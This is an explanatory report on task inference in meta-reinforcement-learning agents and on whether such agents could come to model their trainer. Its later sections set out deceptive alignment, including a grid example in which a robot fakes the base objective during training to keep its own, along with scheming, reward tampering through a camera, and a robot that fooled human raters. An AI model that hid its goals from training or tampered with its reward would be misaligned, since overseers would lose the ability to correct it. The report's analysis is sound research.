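# Task inference in meta-reinforcement-learning agents, and how far it is from modeling the trainer

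## Learning in two loops, and what a model of the trainer would be

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent observes its surroundings, acts on them, and receives a number called the reward. A training procedure adjusts the agent's policy, the function that maps what the agent has observed to its next action, so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and the procedure adjusts it by changing the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as reward over the long run, so a good policy may give up some reward now to get more later.

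Reinforcement learning is slow. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that an agent of that time needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master one Atari game, while the human player in the comparison had practiced for two hours. The agent lacked the prior knowledge that people bring to a new game. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is an attempt to close that gap by training one policy on many tasks, so that the policy learns to adapt to a new task while acting in it.

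*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) illustrates the idea with a robot cook. Every kitchen has its own layout, with pots and spices kept in different places. Training the robot from scratch in each new home would take too long, and its early random movements could be dangerous. Meta-RL would instead train it in many practice kitchens until it had learned how to adapt to a new one. The survey calls this an aspiration; actual robots trained this way do simpler things, such as walking or handling objects. The example can be extended to households that also differ in taste, where nobody tells the robot what they like and it receives a score after each dinner.

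### The two loops

This robot learns in two loops. The outer loop runs across kitchens, and in it a training procedure uses the scores to adjust the weights a little at a time. The inner loop runs within one kitchen and doesn't change the weights. By the third dinner, the robot goes straight to the right drawer because its memory of the first two dinners feeds into each new action. Duan and colleagues described this as a "slow" learner writing a "fast" one into the weights. Moeini and colleagues call the fast part in-context reinforcement learning. DeepMind's XLand agents, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), and their successor AdA (Adaptive Agent) are prominent examples of agents that adapt to unfamiliar games in a simulated 3D world.

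The literature uses "trial" and "episode" in opposite ways. Here, a trial is one attempt at a task (one dinner), and an episode is a series of trials at the same task (a week in one kitchen). The agent keeps its memory throughout an episode and loses it at the end. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), the paper on AdA by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, uses the terms this way to match research on human behavior. Duan and colleagues, and later Beck and colleagues, call the single attempt an episode and the series a trial.

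Leaving out refinements such as the discounting of later rewards, the outer loop looks for weights θ that maximize

J(θ) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ]

where R₁ is the total reward in the first trial of an episode, Rₖ the total in the last, and E an average over tasks drawn from the task distribution, meaning the range of training tasks with their frequencies. The sum is what makes the policy into a learner. A robot that spends the first dinner opening cupboards loses a little on R₁ and gains on every later term. Beck and colleagues note that designers sometimes leave the first trials out of the sum altogether, which encourages bolder exploration.

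In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on a slot machine with two levers. Each lever paid out with a hidden probability, redrawn for every episode of 100 pulls. At each step the network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs, and the training procedure used the same reward to adjust the weights. After 20,000 episodes the researchers froze the weights and ran 300 new episodes, and the network still learned within each episode which lever paid better. Averaged over the five best of 100 training configurations, it lost less to bad pulls than two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the method known to be optimal for this problem. When the researchers removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance was at chance.

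The reward is therefore used in two ways. The policy receives it as an observation, like the sight of a drawer, and a procedure outside the policy uses it to update the weights. Task inference, which means working out from experience within an episode which task one faces, needs the reward only as an observation. The robot can learn that these people like fish without any sign that a computer will use the same score to change its network overnight.

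A robot that has inferred what a household rewards has learned something true about the source of its reward. This might be a first step toward knowing that something scores its behavior and changes the robot in response, or it might be just another fact about the environment, like where the pots are kept.

### Evaluator, trainer and scheming

Several components work together to produce a reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a "reward process" that typically includes a reward function, most often a computer program, and a mechanism that collects sensory data for it. The process may also include a way for users to revise the function. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) adds a further step. After something evaluates the data and assigns a reward, a procedure uses that reward to update the weights. Carlsmith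 mostly groups these parts together, because an agent that does well by one of them in training will usually do well by all of them, but the present question requires distinguishing them.

The evaluator is whatever produces the reward, such as a program, a sensor, a learned model or a person. The trainer is the evaluator together with the procedure that changes the agent's weights in response to reward. If the manufacturer sells the robot cook with its weights frozen, the household can still score dinners and the robot can still adapt to the scores, but the kitchen has no trainer because the robot's weights no longer change. An agent has a model of the trainer if it internally represents either the evaluator or the weight-changing procedure and uses that representation to choose its actions. This definition is generous because it doesn't require the agent to represent both.

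The distinction matters most for scheming. In Carlsmith's terms, a "training-gamer" understands the process that trains it and aims at some part of the reward process instead of at the task. A schemer is a training-gamer that does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems, in pursuit of goals the trainer did not intend. A robot cook that wanted high scores for their own sake would be gaming its training without scheming. A robot cook would be scheming if it served perfect dinners only because low scores would lead the manufacturer to rewrite it before it had the power to pursue some other aim.

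A system cannot scheme without some notion of its own training. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for one kind of advanced model, assuming that it already pursues goals coherently and understands its situation. The estimate does not cover how a model would gain that understanding. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues likewise say in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that what they call deceptive alignment requires some model of the base objective, the criterion by which the outer loop selects or changes the policy. If practice at varied games were enough to produce a model of the trainer, one precondition of scheming could arise without any human text in the training, though knowing about the trainer would not give an agent a motive to deceive it.

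### Five things an agent might infer

Several distinct pieces of knowledge lie between knowing where the pots are and fully understanding one's own training. The ordering below is this report's own.

1. The rules of the world. The cook discovers that this oven runs hot and that one burner is dead. AdA's simulated world hides rules of this sort on purpose: a yellow sphere brought near a black cube may make both vanish and other objects appear.

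2. What earns reward. The cook discovers that this household scores fish high and coriander low. Duan and colleagues built a simple case, a maze with a target in a random place that stays put for the whole episode. Reaching it earns 1 point, each step costs 0.04 and each bump into a wall 0.001. The best policy explores efficiently on the first attempt and, once it has found the target, takes the short way there on later ones.

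3. How the reward comes about. The cook discovers that the score comes from a camera over the table that counts empty plates. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would be drawn to knowledge of this kind. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives their argument in plain words. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, and the agent sees the number through a camera. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view. To find out which of the two matters, the agent can hold up a piece of paper with a different number on it, and the reward then follows the camera.

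4. That reward changes the future policy. The cook predicts that if tonight's roast scores badly, the cook in later kitchens will roast less. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes the effect from outside: reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". An agent with this knowledge would represent the chiseling as well as undergo it. It need not know what holds the chisel. Hubinger and colleagues note that an agent could model the pressure on it without inferring that an optimizer exists.

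5. That the agent is itself such a policy, in training now. The cook might know in general how manufacturers train robot cooks. It is a further step to know that it is one of them, and that this is a practice kitchen where tonight's score will count. That step takes self-locating information, which tells a system which thing in the world it is. A system has situational awareness when it knows that it is a model in training, testing or use, and knows what that process rewards.

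What earns reward and how the reward comes about are harder to separate than the list suggests. In the story of the box and the camera, the agent is only doing task inference. It has two guesses about what earns reward, both fit the evidence, and one of them concerns the measuring equipment. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent may conclude that what satisfied us was the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that". Their argument is about very capable agents under a handful of assumptions, and isn't based on experiments with a trained network. It also covers only the agent's model of the evaluator. The agent learns about paper, lenses and numbers, but doesn't need to know that anyone will change its weights. Scheming, on Carlsmith's definition, requires the agent to know this and to understand that it is the system being trained.

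### Acting on a level without representing it

An agent can also behave as if it had one of these pieces of knowledge without having it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was trained to grasp objects, with rewards based on human judgments of its behavior. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI describes policies like this one as tricking the evaluators. A person who tricked them this way would have the camera and the viewer in mind, but the robot didn't need to. Some of its movements happened to look like a grasp, people rated those movements higher, and the training procedure made them more frequent. The outer loop exploited a weakness in the evaluation, and the policy only had to learn the movements.

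Everitt and colleagues work out when interfering with the reward process would bring an agent more reward, but they do not assume what an agent needs internally to exploit the opportunity. They say advanced causal reasoning may or may not be necessary, since "competence often precedes comprehension", an idea they credit to the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Behavior that exploits the evaluator is therefore weak evidence of a model of the evaluator. A better test would be to freeze the weights, move the camera and watch the hand. If the hand keeps blocking the old line of sight, the policy had learned a movement. If it shifts at once to block the new one, before receiving any reward, the policy is more likely to be using some representation of where the camera is. Even this test needs care with a meta-trained agent, because the inner loop could find the new position by trial and error within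 the episode, without representing where the camera is.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about how an agent might get from inferring a household's tastes to inferring that a trainer exists. Some think task inference is enough, because an agent that meets enough varied tasks scores better the more it knows about what produces its rewards, including the process that selects it. Others think such training gives the agent no reason to take that step, because reward can shape a policy thoroughly without the policy ever representing where the reward comes from or what it does. A third group thinks the missing concepts come from human text, since a language model has read about neural networks, graders and training runs before it receives its first reward.

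## How a meta-trained agent infers a hidden reward function

AdA's designers display its goal to it, for example that a certain cube should be near a certain sphere, but AdA has to work out hidden rules of its world. The designers of other meta-trained agents hide the goal as well as the rules. Such an agent has to infer what earns reward from the rewards it receives, as the robot cook does in a household that never states its tastes.

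RL² is the simplest of these systems. Duan and colleagues draw a new task for each episode and tell the network nothing about its reward function or about how actions change the world. The network receives only its observations, its last action, the last reward and a flag that marks the end of a trial. No component is designed to identify the task, but Duan and colleagues expect the ability to emerge. When different tasks call for different strategies, a policy can earn a high total reward only by acting on which task it is probably facing. RL² isn't programmed to explore either. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the aim of high reward over the whole series already requires exploration.

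### The posterior and the best policy

Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, treat the problem as inference about one hidden fact that stays fixed for the episode, the task w. Before acting, an ideal agent gives each possible task its prior probability p(w), which is how often the designers draw that task. After a history h of observations x, actions a and rewards r, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probabilities the agent should now assign:

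p(w | h) ∝ p(w) · p(x₀ | w) · ∏ₜ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, w) · R(rₜ | xₜ, aₜ, xₜ₊₁, w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One computes the right-hand side for every task, then rescales the results to add up to 1. P and R are the probabilities of the next observation and the reward if w is the true task. A task gains weight when the observed events are likely under it. The agent's action probabilities cancel out because the agent chose its actions without seeing w.

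Leaving out discounting, the best policy π maximizes

Σ_w p(w) · E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … | w, π]

which is the expected total reward averaged over the prior. Such a policy is called Bayes-optimal. It can choose every action from just the current observation and the posterior, because the posterior contains everything in the history that bears on the task.

One of the slot machines in Wang and colleagues' experiments is small enough to work by hand. In task 1, lever A pays a point with probability 0.9 and lever B with probability 0.1. In task 2 the numbers are the other way round. Each task has a prior of one half. Suppose the agent pulls A and wins:

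p(task 1 | win) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second win on A raises this to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988. If the second pull of A loses instead, the history is equally likely under both tasks (0.9 × 0.1 in one, 0.1 × 0.9 in the other) and the posterior returns to 0.5. After only the first win, the next pull of A yields 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 points on average, and a pull of B yields 0.18.

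In this game, the agent learns equally much from either lever, so it can always pull the one that looks better. Wang and colleagues also built a game in which the agent must give up points to get information. Of eleven levers, one gives 5 points and nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and its value identifies the 5-point lever: 0.2 means the second lever. The agent has five pulls. If it starts with the eleventh lever, it can expect 0.55 points from that pull and a total of 20 from the other four. If it instead tries the ordinary levers one by one until it finds the 5-point lever, it can expect 11 in all. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then went straight to the 5-point lever.

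### Networks with a separate estimate of the task

The exact posterior is infeasible to compute for most non-trivial tasks. Humplik and colleagues instead use the true description of each training task, which the designers already have. A separate "belief network" learns to predict that description from the history, and the policy network receives the belief network's internal representation as an input. After training, the belief network works without descriptions. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies this as task inference with privileged information.

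A separate belief network lets researchers watch the estimate change. In one test, a simulated ball had to roll over the tiles of a three-by-three grid in a secret order, one of 704 possible, and it earned a point each time it first completed a longer stretch of the sequence. The probability the network assigned to the true order jumped each time the ball found another tile in the sequence. After the ball had found the first two tiles, the lower left corner and the middle of the bottom row, the network assigned its probability for the third tile to the neighbors of those two. It had learned in training that the possible orders all ran through adjacent tiles.

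*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) does not use the descriptions. Its encoder network turns the history into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, m. A decoder network, used only during training, has to predict the observations and rewards of the whole episode from m and the agent's actions, including steps that haven't happened yet, so m has to carry whatever distinguishes one task from another. The policy acts on the current observation and the encoder's distribution. In a grid with a hidden goal, the trained agent searched the possible squares systematically, and from the third trial on it did as well as a policy that knew the goal from the start. A common shortcut called posterior sampling, in which the agent guesses one likely goal, walks there and guesses again, needed six trials.

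Both designs infer a reward function in a narrow sense. The mathematics represents the evaluator only as R, a rule that assigns probabilities to rewards given what the agent did and what happened next. R could stand for a line of code, a camera over the table or a person, and the difference matters only if it changes the rewards. If two accounts of where the reward comes from predict the same rewards in every training task, this training does not favor an m that distinguishes them.

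### Comparing trained networks with exact Bayesian agents

RL² has no separate belief network to inspect, so it is less obvious that it performs any such inference. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on 14 tasks whose ideal solution they could compute. Ten were prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next toss of a coin of unknown bias, and the other four involved slot machines with two levers. They trained ten networks with memory on each task, in episodes of 20 steps.

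They first compared the networks' behavior with that of Bayes-optimal agents. On prediction tasks, they measured how far the networks' probabilities were from the optimal ones. On slot machines, they compared total rewards, since several policies can be equally good there. Averaged over the ten networks, the trained agents were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal ones. The networks' behavior differed early in training and then converged.

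In their other test, Mikulik and colleagues compared the agents' internal states. An ideal agent for a simple slot machine only has to remember the number of wins and losses on each lever, while the network's memory is a long list of unlabeled numbers. They gave both agents the same sequence of events and trained a small network to translate one agent's memory state into the other's. They then checked whether the translated state was close to the real one and whether it led to the same output. If both checks succeed, one agent can simulate the other.

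Translating from the trained network into the Bayesian agent worked well, but in the other direction the outputs didn't always match. The researchers suspect that the networks store more than they need. A Bayesian agent ends up in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A network may represent the two sequences differently, and nothing in its training rewards merging them.

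In a control for the state comparison, untrained networks often matched the Bayesian states on the slot machines about as closely as trained ones did. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because a large random network ends up in a different memory state for almost every history, so a translator can recover the counts even from an untrained network. Recovering a belief from a network's memory is therefore poor evidence that the network uses it.

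### Beliefs the agent may not have

Bayes-optimal behavior doesn't require explicit beliefs either. In the two-lever game, the agent needs only a counter that goes up by one for each win on A or loss on B and down by one for each loss on A or win on B. The agent pulls A whenever the total is above zero. This policy is exactly Bayes-optimal, yet it contains no probabilities, list of tasks or representation of a reward function. It would also be optimal if the levers paid out with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so an observer couldn't tell from the agent's behavior which odds it had trained on.

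Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* that a fully trained agent acts as if it held beliefs about the hidden task, and that it may compute them internally, but "this is, in general, not necessary". In one experiment, they made the training environment's outcomes depend on the agent's own estimates of how good each outcome would be. The agent came to prefer gambles when the environment favored outcomes it rated highly, and became cautious when the environment favored outcomes it rated poorly. An observer might think the cautious agent believes that something anticipates its plans and interferes with them. The training environment did do this, but a general aversion to variable payoffs would produce the same choices.

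### Hypotheses outside the prior

Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that task. If the prior is zero, the product is zero whatever the evidence, so an exact Bayesian agent can never come to believe a hypothesis that had zero prior probability.

Suppose someone replaces the two-lever machine with one whose levers both pay half the time. The agent pulls A 100 times and sees 50 wins and 50 losses. Each win multiplies the odds of task 1 by nine and each loss divides them by nine, so the agent's probability for task 1 ends where it began, at 0.5. This record is about 10²² times more probable if both levers pay half the time than under either task the agent considers. The agent can't notice this, because its prior doesn't include that possibility. It also can't infer that a camera counts the points, or that these payouts will change how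 it plays tomorrow, if no task in its prior works like that.

This is a theorem about exact Bayesian agents, and a trained network only approximates one. The network has no explicit table of hypotheses in which some are assigned zero probability. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) gives two conditions for the approximation: the network must be expressive enough, and training must find the best solution available to it. Duan and colleagues found a case where training fell short of the second condition. With 10 levers and 100 pulls, RL² averaged 83.5 points against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a near-ideal method designed for such problems. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it fell behind, 438.9 to 463.7. The same kind of network caught up when the researchers trained it to copy the Gittins method, which shows that it could implement a better algorithm than the one reinforcement learning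 had found.

Even successful training does little to determine how an agent behaves outside the task distribution. Many sets of weights behave alike on the training tasks but may behave differently elsewhere, and training picks one of them. Grau-Moya and colleagues use this to detect unfamiliar situations by training several agents from different random starting points and treating disagreement among them as a sign that an input is new. So only an experiment can show whether a network treats the even-odds machine as the ideal agent would, or does something better or worse.

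In such experiments, training transfers to some new tasks and hurts performance on others. Wang and colleagues trained networks on linked levers, whose chances of giving a reward add up to 1, and tested them on different odds. Networks trained on odds of 0.75 and 0.25 did about as well at 0.6 and 0.4 as networks trained on those harder odds. The counter described above would explain this, but not why training on the harder odds transferred poorly to the easier ones. When the researchers unlinked the levers, all the networks trained on linked levers did worse than a network trained on independent ones, because they had learned to rely on the link.

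### Inside agents that learn in context

Recent studies have looked for the mechanism behind this inference. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) analyzed a small transformer, the type of network that underlies current language models. Its outer loop used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The model received a record of exploratory moves through a maze, including any rewards, and learned from correct answers to name the best move from a given spot. As in RL², the inner loop has to find a hidden reward in a new maze with frozen weights.

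On a five-by-five grid, the model came close to the maximum return after the reward had appeared only once in its record. Fang and Rajan trained simple decoders on the model's internal activity, and by the second of three layers these could recover its position and the direction to the goal. The model apparently pieces together a map from neighboring moves, computes the angle to the goal and moves in that direction. In over 60 percent of tests, it took a shortcut that wasn't in its record, compared with 2 percent expected by chance.

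In branching mazes with 127 positions, the model instead marked the remembered moves on the path from the entrance to the reward. At a marked position it took the branch that led to the reward, and anywhere else it went back toward the entrance.

Neither method is planning in the usual sense, which would use the steps between the current position and the goal. The model still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked its access to those steps at the moment of decision. They also found no sign that it relied on estimates of each position's future reward, the standard alternative to planning.

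Earlier studies of behavior had suggested that meta-trained agents plan. Wang and colleagues used a test from neuroscience in which each of two first choices usually leads to its own room but sometimes to the other one. After winning in the room its choice rarely leads to, an agent that repeats what worked will make the same choice again, while an agent that plans will switch, because the other choice leads to that room more often. The trained network switched, though Wang and colleagues cautioned that their result allowed other explanations. Fang and Rajan studied different tasks and networks, and they allow that meta-learning may produce ordinary planning elsewhere. Still, their result makes planning-like behavior weaker evidence of planning.

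Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe planning-like behavior in a richer environment. Their agents, which had a memory but no built-in model of the world, foraged in large arenas with scattered food, water and predators. They explored in widening loops, then returned by direct routes to places they had found. When choosing where to eat, they favored patches they had used less. The layout changed between episodes, but the reward function stayed the same and rewarded the agent for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Within an episode, the agent therefore worked out where things were but had no hidden goal to infer. In some experiments the researchers also trained the network to report its own position, so its knowledge of its position in those experiments doesn't come from reward alone.

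These studies didn't search for a representation of the evaluator. Fang and Rajan decoded positions, directions, values and paths. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list goals, memory span, planning horizon, spatial structure, network capacity and the encoding of task variables as their targets. Their environments would also have been poorly suited to such a search, because a program hidden from the agent computes the reward, and nothing the agent can see or move affects how it does so. A fairer test would vary the scoring equipment from task to task, so that the agent could earn more reward by keeping track of it. It would also compare trained with untrained networks, given what Mikulik and colleagues found, and alter the supposed representation to see whether the agent's actions changed.

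### Does memory with varied tasks produce a learned optimizer?

These systems also support a broader argument. If the best actions differ from task to task, no fixed routine earns much reward across all of them, and any improvement within an episode has to come from memory. Successful training must therefore have produced a network whose memory works as a learning procedure, taking in rewards and changing behavior to get more. That sounds like an optimizer with reward as its target, and a capable enough optimizer of this kind could use knowledge of where its reward comes from.

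Good evidence supports the claim about a learning procedure. Wang and colleagues trained a network on levers whose odds of reward shifted quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network inferred which kind of episode it was in and revised its choices faster when the odds were less stable. Its weights were frozen, so this adjustment came from the inner loop and not from weight updates in the outer loop.

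However, memory and variety don't guarantee the result. In another of Wang and colleagues' games, the network had to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures earned a reward. Even with the better of two designs and the best settings, only 43 percent of training runs reached top performance. Humplik and colleagues trained agents on about 600 of their secret tile orders, but the agents still did worse on new ones.

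The word "optimizer" also implies more than the argument has shown. Hubinger and colleagues reserve it for a system that searches among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. The counter for the two-lever game raises reward over an episode without such a search, and the maze model found its goal with a few marks and a default direction. Both would count as learning procedures, but neither has an objective that could become directed at the evaluator.

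It also doesn't follow that the inner loop pursues reward. Task inference needs reward only as evidence, and the network doesn't have to represent the total that training maximizes. In the eleven-lever game, the network used a payout of 0.2 from one lever as a pointer to lever two, and a payout of 1 from that lever would have been no more useful. Wang and colleagues gave each possible payout its own input line, so the input did not indicate that 5 was more than 0.2. The network learned which lever to pull after each signal, and the outer loop ensured that those levers paid.

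## The view that task inference leads on to modeling the trainer

The counter for the two-lever game would play no better if it represented whatever scores it. People who expect task inference to lead to modeling the trainer can accept this, because their argument is about agents that must do well on a much wider range of tasks. Such an agent benefits from knowing what its tasks have in common, and they all come from one process that hands them out, scores them and changes the agent. The fullest case for this view combines three lines of work. Hubinger and colleagues explain how training could gradually build up knowledge of the base objective. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that learns its goal from reward has to consider where the reward comes from. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, describes what happens when people do the scoring.

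### Pursuing the base objective or knowing about it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* conjectures that, with enough training in diverse enough environments, a learned optimizer may eventually have to represent the base objective in full. It could internalize the objective, which means pursuing it, or only model it, which means having accurate beliefs about it while possibly pursuing something else. For example, a cook that has internalized a household's tastes aims to make dinners the household likes, while a cook that only models those tastes can predict the score of every dish but may have a different aim, such as using up an ingredient.

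A network internalizes an objective through the outer loop's changes to its weights, but it can come to model an objective through its inputs, the way a meta-trained agent learns about a new household. However, Hubinger and colleagues note an exception that matters for meta-RL. The outer loop can also store information about the base objective in the weights without making it part of what the network pursues. Their example is a prior over tasks, and agents like RL² behave as if they had one.

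Hubinger and colleagues' argument for gradual learning relies on this prior. Suppose a change in the weights gives the cook a slightly better estimate of how many households like fish. Its first dinners score a little higher, so the outer loop keeps the change. A better estimate of how many households avoid salt also helps, whether or not the first change happened. Since each piece of information helps independently, they see an "approximately monotonically increasing path" that training could follow.

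The independence matters because the outer loop searches locally. It adjusts each weight according to what would help now, given the current values of all the others, so it has trouble building a mechanism that helps only once several parts are in place. It avoids that problem when each small step brings its own gain. Hubinger and colleagues add that an agent could in principle learn the effects of weight updates like any other regularity in its world, without an explicit model of the optimizer. They think even agents of quite modest ability might be able to do this.

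### Three visits to B against one

They use a small example to show why an agent might hide its own objective once it understood its training. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, at the top left, in as few steps as possible. The robot's own objective is to reach corner B, at the top right, in as many episodes as possible. The first two of the five episodes are training, and if the robot heads for B in either of them, the training procedure permanently changes its objective to A. After the second episode, the weights stay fixed.

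If the robot goes to B in the first episode, it will go to A in the other four and visit B only once. Waiting until the second episode also yields one visit. If the robot goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. It therefore visits B most often by behaving as if A were its goal during training. If only one episode followed training instead of three, hiding its objective would gain the robot nothing, since either plan would yield one visit.

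If the robot can't tell which episode it is in, it can go to B with some fixed probability each time, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that this can beat always going to B. The gain in this grid is small. The best probability yields about 1.13 visits on average instead of 1.

The example can't show that practice on grids would teach a robot about its training, because it stipulates that the robot already knows all these rules. Hubinger and colleagues call the robot's behavior deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

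1. The agent has an objective that extends across weight updates. Without one, it has no reason to care what an update does to it.

2. The agent can model the fact that something is selecting it for a particular base objective, and has some model of what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no reason to give up anything in the current episode.

3. The agent expects the threat of modification to go away, either because training ends or because of something the agent does. If the threat were permanent, waiting would gain it nothing.

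Task inference bears mainly on the second condition, which requires a model of the selection pressure but not of the optimizer behind it. The first condition is harder to connect with task inference. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage an objective that spans updates. They think the most plausible case is a training setup that needs such an objective, for instance because actions have permanent consequences across episodes. An agent like AdA, which starts every episode with an empty memory, is not an obvious example.

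### Does a prior over tasks reveal a selector?

A prior over tasks is knowledge of tasks, and it's not obvious why an agent should learn anything from it about what selected them. A cook that expects seven in ten households to like fish knows something about households, but it may have no idea that a manufacturer chose them.

The Bayesian formula supports this objection. The process that chose the tasks affects the best policy only through p(w), the probability of each task. Suppose one cook takes the mix of households as given, while another believes that a manufacturer chose it to make cooks versatile. If both put the chance of fish-lovers at 0.7 and agree on everything else about the tasks, they will serve the same dinners and earn the same scores, so the outer loop will not favor the second cook.

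Hubinger and colleagues suggest that an agent might examine its prior, ask why it gets these tasks and infer that an optimizer exists. Training would favor this reasoning only if it improved the agent's predictions somewhere, perhaps in unfamiliar tasks. Suppose that every practice kitchen, however odd, has contained everything needed for dinner. A cook that credits this to a designer will expect a strange tool in a new kitchen to have a use, and try it. People reason this way in video games, where a key on the floor usually opens something.

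But a simpler rule, "objects in kitchens are usually useful", would produce the same behavior without the agent representing a designer. Representing the designer becomes worthwhile only if it accounts for many such regularities more compactly than a separate rule for each. That is more likely if people design the tasks with a purpose in mind than if a program draws them at random.

Even then, the cook would have inferred only that something selects its tasks. A manufacturer could choose kitchens for a cook without scoring its dinners or changing its weights. To learn about its training, the cook would need evidence about itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggest one source: an agent might notice that it is well designed for some goal and wonder why. A meta-trained agent would have good evidence of this kind, because it begins each episode with no memories but already knows how to search a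 kitchen. To conclude that something must have happened before the episode began, though, it would have to treat its own skill as something to explain, and the explanation wouldn't improve tonight's dinner.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have to be much more advanced to examine the prior or to reason about its own design. They find it more plausible that an agent would learn about its situation from information in its surroundings. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might receive data on current AI and recognize its own circumstances in it. The system would then get the idea of a trainer from that data, not from practice at varied tasks.

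### From what earns reward to how it arrives

Cohen and colleagues start from what happens within an episode. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes the two guesses the agent could make about its reward in the example of the box and the camera. In the distal model, the reward is the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. Other proximal models are possible, such as one in which the reward is the number sent down a wire after software has read the image.

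Holding up a false number tests the two models against each other, but the result can only count against the distal model, in which reward follows the box. The agent receives the signal as its reward, so it can never observe the reward following the box instead of the signal.

A Hear This Idea host asks whether trainers could stage such cases in advance and tell the agent that they don't count. Cohen answers that the trainers would need some way to tell it, such as a button. The proximal model would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which is a little more complicated but still fits. He leaves open whether enough such measures could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it.

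This argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about its reward. Some critics doubt that it would, since an agent might earn plenty of reward without trying to. Cohen replies in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, with an example that closely resembles meta-RL. An agent faces a series of new video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it has to spend some early plays finding out what earns reward and then pursue it. A critic answered that people start with expectations about what counts as success in a game and adjust them as they play. Cohen thinks this amounts to the same strategy if reward is the measure of success. He adds that an agent that has found this strategy effective in games should at least consider it elsewhere.

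The example supports only part of Cohen's conclusion. An agent that learns "coins earn points" can act on this for the rest of its 50 plays. It could also learn that a program reads the coin counter and issues the reward, but this would make no difference unless it could reach the program. Cohen's essay does not distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge. It treats "what is my reward function?" as equivalent to "how do I manipulate the world to get reward?" and gives a button in an office as a possible answer, which would apply only if the agent's environment included an office.

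The formal argument takes the agent's world into account through six assumptions about "sufficiently advanced" agents, by which Cohen means agents capable of taking over the world. AdA is far from that, but comparing it with the assumptions shows which ingredients its training already provides.

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about how its environment works. AdA may meet a narrow version of this, since it works out the hidden rules of its simulated world on a human timescale. It doesn't have to guess what earns reward, because it observes its goal.

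2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. AdA roughly does so in its behavior, within its own range of tasks, because its training rewards exploration that pays off in later trials. The assumption isn't trivial, since Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that violates it.

3. The agent has no large inductive bias against the proximal model, meaning that it doesn't consider it far less plausible from the start. Cohen's own exception is an agent that has only ever seen chess. For that agent, "winning brings reward" is a much simpler theory than one involving Earth, a computer and a memory cell. AdA has only ever seen a simulated world, so it probably fails this assumption for the same reason.

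4. Experiments that separate the two models are possible and cheap. AdA can move objects around, but no object stands between the reward program and the agent. Unless the simulator has a bug that the agent can exploit, AdA fails here too.

5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it. The achievement in question is secure control over its own reward. AdA's actions are confined to the simulation, so it lacks the range this assumption calls for.

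6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win. Cohen has in mind a contest with people over resources and infrastructure, which is well beyond AdA.

The first four assumptions are enough for an agent to run the experiment and adopt a proximal model, and the last two concern what it could do afterwards. Of the first four, AdA meets only the first two, and only in a narrow form. More games in the same simulator might strengthen both, but would do little for the third and fourth, which depend on what the agent's world contains and what the agent can touch. To meet those, the designers would have to put the scoring equipment into the world, where the agent could see and interfere with it.

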